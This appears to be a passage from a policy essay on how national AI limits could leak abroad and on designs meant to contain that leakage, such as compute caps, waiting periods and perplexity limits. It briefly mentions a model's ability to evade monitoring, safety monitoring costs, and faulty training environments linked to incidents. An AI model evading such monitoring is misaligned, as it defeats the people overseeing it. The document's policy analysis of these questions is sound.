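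The president already has two strong tools. Under the Export Administration Regulations, taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells it, and the president can change which items need permission to leave. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions involving foreigners if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The president can use either without a vote in Congress, and violations can lead to prison.

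A frontier AI developer could not realistically leave the United States in secret. It would have to move millions of chips and hundreds or thousands of employees, whereas smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time. The company could abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but it would struggle to replace them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. Chip manufacturers rely on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them to refuse the company's orders. Almost every major bank does business in the United States and would also have to turn the company away.

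The legal part of this argument is stronger than the political prediction, which is untested because no frontier developer has tried to leave. One objection is that the current administration has relaxed some controls on chip sales to China, so it might also let a company leave. Redwood Research replies that chip sales earn money for American companies, while a departing developer would take its profits elsewhere. The US government can also tighten the chip controls later, but it would struggle to bring a company back.

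The argument covers only departures from the country, so it doesn't apply to a limit set by a single state. Export law doesn't stop a developer from moving a training run from California to Texas, as some companies moved their refining when California limited carbon. Export law also does little to stop individuals from leaving. Redwood Research accepts that people could probably leave with their private money, and some might found a new company abroad, though they would have to start without the old company's chips or weights.

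If the argument is right, relocation would do little to weaken a federal limit, and a developer that threatens to leave over one is probably bluffing. Foreign rivals could still catch up.

The closest thing to a counterexample is the case of Manus, an AI agent launched in March 2025 by a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. That summer the start-up rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the company in December. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks of the news, and in April 2026 they ordered the parties to cancel the sale. In August Manus said it would resume operating independently (CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026)).

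Manus moved to Singapore, but China still undid its sale months later. The order targeted the sale rather than the earlier move, which suggests that a government may find it easier to block a deal than to bring back a team. Manus also had far less to move than a company with millions of chips. The case shows that an AI company can move, but not that a safety limit drove it out, because the dispute was about national security and who should own the technology.

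### Data centres and chips

The computing power a company uses can move to another country while the company stays at home. The best evidence comes from US controls on advanced chips, which the government has expanded since October 2022 to hold back Chinese AI. These controls restrict an input and don't set safety standards for models, but they are the longest-running national limit on AI development.

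A Chinese developer that cannot buy the best American chips can rent them in a third country. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the company is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Renting and smuggling both give the developer the chips' computing power, but the rules long failed to cover renting. The Republican congressman Michael Lawler complained that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access.

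Estimates of chip smuggling are large and uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the computing power of Nvidia's H100 chip. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

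Trade records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including computing rented from Western cloud providers. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is about a quarter of that larger total. ChinaTalk also estimated that Chinese companies need 2.8 million H100-equivalents for their work, but it warns that the close match could be luck.

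These figures cover the computing China gained outside the controls, but they don't include the number of chips it would have bought legally without them. If that number was 2 million H100-equivalents, smuggling would have replaced 33% of the lost sales at Epoch AI's median estimate, 15% at its lowest and 80% at its highest. If it was 5 million, the median falls to 13%. Rented computing would add to each percentage.

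The United States has also loosened the limit. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, and a rule in January allowed officials to approve sales case by case. IFP (2026), an American think tank, estimated that this could allow sales of up to a million chips. If China received them all, its AI developers would get about four times as much computing power as China's own factories could supply that year. Because these sales are legal, they result from a weaker limit rather than leakage.

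In November 2026 the United States closed much of the rental gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS (2026)). Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

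"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the official scale of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly the power of 760 H100s, which is tiny next to the totals above. Data centres that operate as a single system count as one. Splitting a large training run between unconnected sites would not help much, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

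The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. It is therefore too early to know whether Chinese companies will lose this computing power or replace it with smuggled and Chinese-made chips.

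The design addresses a weakness of limits based on where chips are located. Under the old rules, a Chinese company could use restricted chips as long as the chips stayed in Malaysia. The new test depends on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters, so moving the work to another country no longer avoids the limit if the supplier knows who the customer is.

### Would a higher price be enough to move computing?

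Chip controls cut off supply, which gives buyers a strong reason to look elsewhere. A rule that only makes computing somewhat more expensive might have much less effect. In *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?*, a study for the German Environment Agency, Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues (2025) examined whether carbon prices push AI computing towards countries with cheaper, dirtier electricity.

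Much AI development and use could technically move between countries. An operator can quickly send work to another data centre over the internet, or build the next data centre in a country without a carbon price. Schmid and colleagues still expect such leakage to be moderate. The industry is growing fast, and companies can pass the extra cost on to their customers. Corporate climate targets and data protection rules also discourage moves.

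This conclusion rests mainly on economic theory and a map of existing capacity, not on observed moves. But it fits the evidence from California, where production moved to plants with spare capacity. OpenAI presumably had few idle data centres to shift work to in September 2026, when a shortage of computing power forced it to turn away new subscribers. Schmid and colleagues warn that leakage could grow if the industry builds too many data centres in places with dirty electricity.

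A safety rule could cost more than a carbon price. If only one country required monitoring like OpenAI's, which adds about 20% to computing costs, a shortage of computing would discourage companies from moving existing work. But the rule could still influence where they built next.

Schmid and colleagues also found that the United States and China already have most of the world's AI computing, so a strict European limit on training could drive relatively little training out of Europe. Europe influences foreign developers mainly through its customers.

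### Products held back from Europe

Some companies have responded to European rules by delaying products instead of moving. AI regulation researchers Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI in Europe and blamed legal uncertainty.

The best-known delays ended within two years. Apple began releasing Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, on American iPhones in October 2024 and brought it to iPhones in the EU about five months later. Meta launched its assistant in the EU in March 2025, about a year and a half after the American launch and at first with fewer features. Apple had objected to the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and the Irish privacy regulator had questioned Meta's plan to train models on people's posts. These cases are evidence about European digital rules in general, and only weak evidence about what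 a safety limit would do.

A delayed launch displaces much risk only if Europeans turn to something less safe while they wait, such as an open-weight model without monitoring.

Companies sometimes leave a country permanently, as Google and Meta did when they pulled out of China rather than follow its censorship laws. A government can also restrict foreigners' access to products. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

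### Users: Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the episode to study how programmers work without ChatGPT and looked for signs that Italians were evading the ban.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first version of their paper, found that the ban reduced software releases by some Italian programmers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. On an average day, 2.4% of those who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points over the first two working days. The paper became known for finding that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50%, but broader measures of this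 group's output showed no clear change, and neither did releases by people without an affiliation. The effect on releases disappeared over the next three working days that the study covered.

A later version of this paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced it and followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it, then subtracted the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy. This removes changes common to all four countries, such as those caused by the approach of Easter.

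The ban had no statistically significant overall effect on output. The chance that an Italian user produced something on a given day rose by 0.6 percentage points, from an average of about 23%. Italians closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks), however. Among people with newer accounts, output rose by 1.9 percentage points, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. Project owners also accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes before the ban. Neither version follows programmers beyond 11 April, so they don't show what happened when ChatGPT came back.

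Many Italians seem to have looked for a way around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points above this estimate on a scale with a maximum of 100. They averaged 21 points above it over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by between 9% and 10%, while ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

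These numbers show interest in avoiding the ban but do not give a leakage rate. Searching for a VPN is not the same as using one, and nobody counted how many Italians got back into ChatGPT. Some may have switched to legal alternatives, such as GitHub's coding assistant. The lack of an overall fall in output could mean that most programmers got round the ban, or that they didn't depend much on ChatGPT in early 2023.

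Italians who used a VPN to get around the 2023 ban reached the same ChatGPT with the same safeguards, so each visit was about as risky as before. A ban today might instead push some users to open-weight models without safeguards, which are far more capable than in 2023.

### Four ways national rules could settle

Lancieri and colleagues treat regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies comply or evade. The government then decides whether to pursue the evaders, after which companies can leave the market. In Italy, OpenAI complied, while some of its users apparently evaded the rules.

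When many governments play at once, the game can end in four ways. The last column places the rules of 2026 in the model.

| Outcome | When it arises | Signs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Companies can afford to follow different rules in different places | The EU's AI Act, lighter American rules, and separate Chinese rules for AI services |
| Harmonisation | Differences become so costly that governments align their rules | The United States and China have opened a dialogue and an incident channel, but share no binding rules on models |
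| One regime imposed on all | Making separate versions costs more than following the strictest rule everywhere | No clear case in AI yet |
| Fragmentation | Governments accept high costs to control the technology themselves | American chip controls and China's draft export controls |

The United States is fairly permissive about what AI companies may build but increasingly strict about who else may use it. In January 2025 the Trump administration cancelled several safety and transparency requirements, which Lancieri and colleagues interpret as an invitation for companies to move there. By mid-2026 the same administration had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models and delayed OpenAI's.

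China is adding rules for its own market piece by piece. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao reports that the country introduced measures on AI ethics, agents and human-like AI in July 2026. A comprehensive AI law was on the legislature's plan for both 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that no official draft had appeared.

Lancieri and colleagues predicted in 2025 that countries would act independently on sensitive matters such as computing and data, but cooperate where they benefited from it. This prediction has held up well so far. In the academic article behind it (*AI regulation*, 2025), Lancieri expects any harmonisation to begin among groups of countries with similar interests.

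### The Brussels effect

The third outcome in the table is the opposite of displacement, because a limit in one place leads companies to follow it elsewhere too. When the EU required USB-C charging ports, Apple switched its phones worldwide. People call this the Brussels effect.

Suppose European sales are worth €500 million a year to a developer. Following the EU's rule in the rest of the world too would cost C, and making a separate European version would cost V. The developer would apply the rule everywhere if C is smaller than both V and €500 million. It would make a separate European version if V is the smallest of the three. If both costs exceed €500 million, it would stay out of Europe.

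For AI, V depends on what the rule covers. Anthropic already sells one underlying model as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with different safeguards, so a Europe-only filter would probably be cheap. But if a rule covers how developers train the underlying model, a separate European version could require a second training run. Rules on training should therefore spread more easily than rules on what a chatbot may answer.

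The EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the accompanying voluntary code of practice. A company that tests a model's safety for Europe also learns something about the model it sells elsewhere. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, which are also part of the European code. These developments are consistent with a Brussels effect, in which EU rules influence company practices and laws elsewhere.

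These cases are not strong evidence that EU rules have spread to other countries. OpenAI had published its framework years earlier and updated it in April 2025, before the EU obligations began, so it might have kept the framework without them. California had its own reasons to regulate companies based there. Meta refused to sign the European code, and the US federal government was moving away from European-style rules. Better evidence would be a safeguard that a company introduced for the EU and then kept in countries that didn't require it.

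Developers can also copy one another's safety practices without government involvement, and the United Nations University essay points out that this can happen faster than countries can negotiate a treaty.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Companies would need permission to export some and could not export others. The controls would cover sales of technology to foreigners, foreign takeovers, and copies of unpublished restricted models that run on computers abroad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. The Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) presents the Manus affair as an important push towards the new policy.

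The restrictions would cover any large model that met one of three tests: using at least 10²⁶ computing operations, having at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking among the world's ten most capable models. But the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. According to 荣, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but their open versions would be exempt. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion, but it is closed, so the restrictions would apply. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but its ranking would bring it under the restrictions if its weights were not already public.

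The exemption is practical because China cannot recall weights that people around the world have already downloaded. But the controls would therefore do nothing about the copies that are hardest to monitor, even though the commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and changes malicious software by itself.

The effect of the controls depends heavily on how officials treat future open releases. AsiaOne reports that the ministry promised simpler licensing for exports of open-source technology, which suggests that some new releases might need permission first. If officials refused to license a model with dangerous hacking skills, the controls could keep that capability scarce for longer. If they approved nearly everything, developers could put a model beyond the controls by publishing it. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the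 month after the draft rules appeared, before they were final.

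## Measures that extend a limit beyond its own border

China's draft rules are meant to stop dangerous technology from leaving the country. A country that limits its own developers has a different problem, because those developers can lose customers to foreign products that aren't limited. Climate and bank regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, and most plans for extending an AI limit abroad resemble something they have tried.

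### Charging for carbon at the border

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism makes importers pay roughly what a European producer would pay for the same emissions. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have had to report emissions since October 2023. For goods imported since 1 January 2026, they must also buy certificates, whose price follows the price of permits in the EU's emissions trading system.

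European factories still get many of their permits free, so the EU gives importers a matching discount. Both the free permits and the discount shrink each year and disappear in 2034.

Suppose a trader imports 1,000 tonnes of steel from a mill that emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne. Assume that a permit costs €75 and that the EU's benchmark for free permits is 1.4 tonnes. In 2026 the discount covers 97.5% of the benchmark, so the trader owes

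(2 − 0.975 × 1.4) × 1,000 × €75 = €47,625

In 2034, with no discount, the carbon charge on the same shipment would be €150,000. If the mill had already paid a carbon price of €10 a tonne at home, the trader could deduct €20,000. This gives the mill's government a reason to price carbon itself, since otherwise the EU collects the money.

The charge also rewards cleaner production from the start. If the mill cut its emissions to 1.4 tonnes, the 2026 bill would fall to €2,625. Each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided saves the full €75, even while the discount keeps the total low.

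It is too early to measure the effect on leakage. Certificates for 2026 imports don't go on sale until February 2027, so any change in trade so far reflects what companies expect to pay. The best evidence still comes from simulations like those Branger and Quirion collected, in which border adjustments cut average leakage from 14% to 6%. Some governments are moving in the direction the EU hoped for. China extended its national trading system to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and Britain plans its own border charge from 2027, but both had other reasons to act.

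A foreign company can reduce what it owes under Europe's carbon border charge without reducing its emissions. If it owns a clean mill and a dirty one, it can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the dirty steel elsewhere. Manufacturers can also avoid the charge by making steel into products that it doesn't cover, which is why the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to add about 180 such products. The charge doesn't protect European exporters from cheaper competitors abroad. India and other exporting countries object that it shifts the cost of European climate policy onto poorer producers, and Russia has complained to the World Trade Organization.

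The closest counterpart for AI is a rule that a developer must pass safety tests before selling in a country. The EU's AI Act already puts duties on developers who sell general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. Britain has considered a similar law. After a meeting of experts on the planned bill, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, suggested that it cover any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom.

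A test for market access is cruder than a carbon charge. The charge rises with every tonne emitted, whereas a developer that narrowly fails a test loses the whole market and one that narrowly passes has no reason to improve. Developers could also sell a model with safeguards in Europe and one without them elsewhere, just as a steel company with two mills could send steel from its cleaner mill to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

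Checks at market entry are also harder to apply to open-weight models than to steel, because steel has to pass through a port, while anyone can download a model. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues proposed attracting open-weight developers with free evaluations and safety certificates. That might work for a company that wants business customers, but probably not for one that doesn't care what its users do. Checks at market entry also miss models that a developer uses only for its own research, which are the greatest concern for people who fear AI improving itself.

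### Applying another country's limit

Basel III lets regulators require banks to hold extra capital when credit is growing dangerously fast. This extra capital, called the countercyclical buffer, normally ranges from 0% to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. Each country sets the rate for loans to its own borrowers, and under an arrangement called reciprocity, regulators in other countries make their own banks apply that rate to loans they make there.

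A bank's buffer is the average of these rates, weighted by where it lends. If a bank makes 60% of its loans at home, where the rate is 0.5%, and 40% in a neighbouring country with a rate of 2%, it needs

0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 2% = 1.1%

If the neighbour raises its rate to 2.5%, the bank's buffer rises to 1.3%, although its own government has changed nothing.

Reciprocity closes part of the gap that let foreign branches in Britain take over about a third of the lending that regulated banks gave up. Their home countries' rules would now apply the British buffer rate to British loans. But reciprocity is compulsory only for buffer rates up to 2.5%, and it doesn't automatically cover requirements that a regulator sets for individual banks, which were the kind that foreign branches' lending partly offset in Britain.

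The capital buffer also applies only to banks, so an investment fund that makes the same loan doesn't have to hold it. A buffer that covers only some kinds of loans can also shift a bank's lending toward other kinds. Switzerland activated a buffer in 2013 that applied only to home mortgages, and the economists Auer, Matyunina and Ongena found that banks with more of these mortgages then expanded their lending to businesses faster.

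Mutual recognition of audits, in which one country accepts another's safety tests, is the AI proposal that sounds most like reciprocity. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph suggests that coalitions of countries adopt it so that responsible developers face fewer duplicate audits. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues wanted Britain to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible but keep the power to act directly in an emergency.

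Mutual recognition saves work, but it doesn't protect a strict limit as well as reciprocity does. Under Basel III's reciprocity rule, the foreign regulator enforces the stricter country's requirement. With mutual recognition, the stricter country instead accepts the foreign regulator's verdict, so developers may choose whichever auditor is easiest to satisfy. An American testing body would follow the Basel rule more closely if it applied Britain's pass mark to any American model sold in Britain.

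Shared testing is still one of the more promising areas for cooperation. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas, partly by how easily companies could exploit differences between countries. It finds strong benefits from international rules on model evaluations, incident monitoring and oversight of companies that supply computing power, and lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution and data privacy.

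### Regulating the owner

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had a holding company in Luxembourg, banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and much of its management in London. No supervisor could see the whole group, which made it easier to hide losses by moving them around. Regulators closed it in 1991. A year later, the committee that writes the Basel rules said that one authority should supervise each international banking group as a whole. Under this approach, called consolidated supervision, a bank can't escape a capital requirement just by moving a loan to a subsidiary.

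The success of group-wide supervision depends on where supervisors draw the edge of the group. Before the 2007 crisis, banks held loans in separate companies that stayed outside the banks' consolidated accounts. Success also depends on whether the group can refuse supervision. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set up a voluntary programme to supervise large investment banks as whole groups, and five joined. By late September 2008 one had failed, two had agreed to sell themselves to ordinary banks, and two had become bank holding companies. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme and said voluntary regulation did not work.

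In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating any developer whose annual spending on AI research or computing passes a threshold, regardless of the size of its models.

They mainly argue that model size has become a poor guide to danger. SB 1047, a California bill, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a much smaller version of its o1 model. It almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

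Counting operations is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include the computing used to generate training data, or a failed run that the developer had to restart. A developer could also use a regulated model to design a more efficient one that falls below the threshold. A rule that applies to the company rather than the model avoids most of these questions. It can also cover things that are not properties of any model, such as how well the company protects its research secrets.

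Regulating the owner therefore works well against displacement inside a company, because moving risky work from one model to another no longer avoids the rule. It does little about displacement between companies. A spending threshold might cover the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind but miss a leaner rival that learns from their models. Chinese companies pose a similar problem, since they stay within months of the frontier on a small fraction of the leaders' computing budgets. A developer might also pay a nominally independent partner to do the work it wants to hide, much as the banks did with their separate companies.

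### One cap for everyone

When members of a group share one cap, activity can move between them without raising the total. Christoph proposed such a cap for AI in a World Economic Forum article in February 2026. A regulator would limit the computing power available for high-stakes training runs over a given period, and developers would need permits to use it. Safer developers would need fewer permits for the same run, and anyone with spare permits could sell them.

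Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits and two developers each plan a run of 60 units. Independent evaluators judge the first developer's safeguards to be good and multiply its requirement by 0.8, so it needs 48 permits. The second developer has weaker safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 90. Together they need 138 permits, so they can't both go ahead. If the second developer improved its safeguards enough to get a multiplier of 0.8, the two runs would need 96 permits in total and both could proceed.

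This gives developers a financial reason to invest in safety, but the evaluators have to get the multipliers right. If they gave the second developer 0.8 without a real improvement, the cap would appear to hold while total risk rose. Bank regulators have the same problem with risk weights, which banks have an incentive to push down. Christoph acknowledges this but argues that imperfect pricing is better than none, and points out that emissions under the EU's system have fallen by about 47%. Recessions and renewable energy subsidies also contributed to that fall.

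A shared cap would also bring the waterbed effect to AI. If a binding cap had existed in August 2026, OpenAI's pause might have freed permits for its competitors. For a voluntary pause to lower the total, the regulator would have to cancel the unused permits, as the EU has done with some of its surplus emissions permits.

Christoph lists other weaknesses. Computing power is not itself a harm, and regulators would have to decide which training runs are high-stakes. Developers might split a large run into pieces that each stay below the threshold. Carbon markets took years to calibrate after governments issued too many permits. Governments could also use an AI monitoring system to surveil private companies. To deter cheating, the proposal includes random audits with rising penalties, which should make compliance cheaper than evasion.

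The link between computing power and capability is also weakening. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now make much of their progress through other methods, including distillation and training models to reason. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early on that this shift would undermine laws based on scale.

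Computing permits differ from carbon permits because a unit of computing power yields more capability as training methods improve, while a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect however it is emitted. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability halved each year, the effective training allowed under a constant cap would double each year, and the regulator would have to halve the number of permits annually to hold capability steady.

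### The proposals of November and December 2026

On 30 November 2026 both leading American developers called for limits that would apply to more than one company. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The education researcher Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism has some merit because a limit that moves whenever a developer judges its own safeguards to be good enough would not restrain much, so who makes that judgement matters more than where the first limit is set.

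In an essay published the same day, Amodei calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would place outside evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. It would also slow the use of AI to improve AI by making developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a shorter version of this measure.

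Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting period in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Both delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei has argued could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

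Companies can also get around a waiting period. If the law barred a company only from using its own new models, its researchers could use a rival's latest public model instead. Delaying public release as well would prevent this, but customers would get new models later.

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company use at most 15% of its compute to make AI more capable. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by about a year. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its compute for this research. Under the cap, it could use much of the difference to serve customers, which would bring in some revenue while its AI progress slowed.

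In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a compute cap to slow research immediately and a deployment lag to slow it more in the long run. They slightly prefer the cap but would ideally use both.

### Can a limit on perplexity work?

OpenAI has also suggested a way to measure how far a model has progressed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed on 22 November that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

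Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives probability p to each token that actually comes next, then

loss = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^loss

Better predictions give a lower loss. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and has since dropped below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, as the formula does, a fall from 0.99 to 0.70 means that the typical probability assigned to the right token rises from 37% to 50%.

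Comparing loss per token across companies requires an adjustment, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token (Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits it into 125 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63, and only the second crosses a limit of 0.70. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of the problem, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were not hard.

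On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) with the more basic objection that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. Kaplan also published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. The comparisons in the next table come from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

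| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A cap on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and nearly all its progress in that period came from later training. A cap set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of that progress. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a cap would restrict more now than it would have then.

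Kaplan's first two objections to a cap are that its measure misses later training and is easy to game. The third is that a cap would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, shifting work within a company from a limited stage of training to an unlimited one. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce behaviour that developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

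The leakage formula from the start also applies here. Suppose a cap prevents 10 units of capability gain from pretraining, and a developer recovers 6 of them through extra reinforcement learning. If both kinds of gain are equally risky, leakage is 60%. If each unit from reinforcement learning is twice as risky, leakage is 120% and the cap increases total risk. Nobody has measured how much of the lost gain developers would recover or how the risks per unit compare. Developers are already investing heavily in reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much more of it a cap would cause.

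Developers could also game the measure. Kaplan says they could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest an extreme case, a very capable model built without the letter Z. It would presumably score badly on ordinary text. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives.

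Lawmakers have made similar mistakes before. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes a 1967 treaty that banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that followed an orbital path but came down before completing an orbit. The missile did not violate the treaty, which banned placing the weapons in orbit rather than the surprise attacks that people feared.

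Perplexity can still be useful, but there is disagreement over how much to rely on this one convenient measure. Pachocki's essay acknowledges that missing the effects of later training is a challenge, and it also asks for limits based on "other measurements." Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on perplexity would do some good, but less than other proposals.

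### Incumbents, verification and China

Critics of shared limits worry that the leading companies will write rules that protect their own position. This is most plausible for permits and audits. Large companies can spread the fixed cost of an audit over more sales, and they can outbid small ones if permits are auctioned. If a government instead gave out free permits based on past computing use, it would reward the companies that had already built the largest models.

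A cap on capability reduces the leaders' advantage because it stops them first and lets others catch up, so a company that wanted to protect its lead would be unwise to propose one. A spending threshold like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would also not apply to most start-ups. Competition is still a reason to have a public authority set the limit, since an agreement among rivals to slow down could also keep prices high.

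Verification is a harder problem. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a good one. Almost any limit on AI research can fail if the developer has computing power that nobody monitors. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) makes this point even about rules that never mention computing, such as waiting periods. A company could say it was waiting while using the new model for research in an unmonitored data centre.

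Lifland's answer is to have companies report what they use their chips for and have outside auditors check. Dean and Larsen (2026) admit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on the proposal's website, that basic logs would not be enough to verify a slowdown. They think that with further safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. This is a design estimate that nobody has tested on a company with a strong reason to hide its work. If it is right, and the error is a share of total compute, a company with a 15% cap might be using around 21%. That would weaken the limit but keep most of the reduction from 64%.

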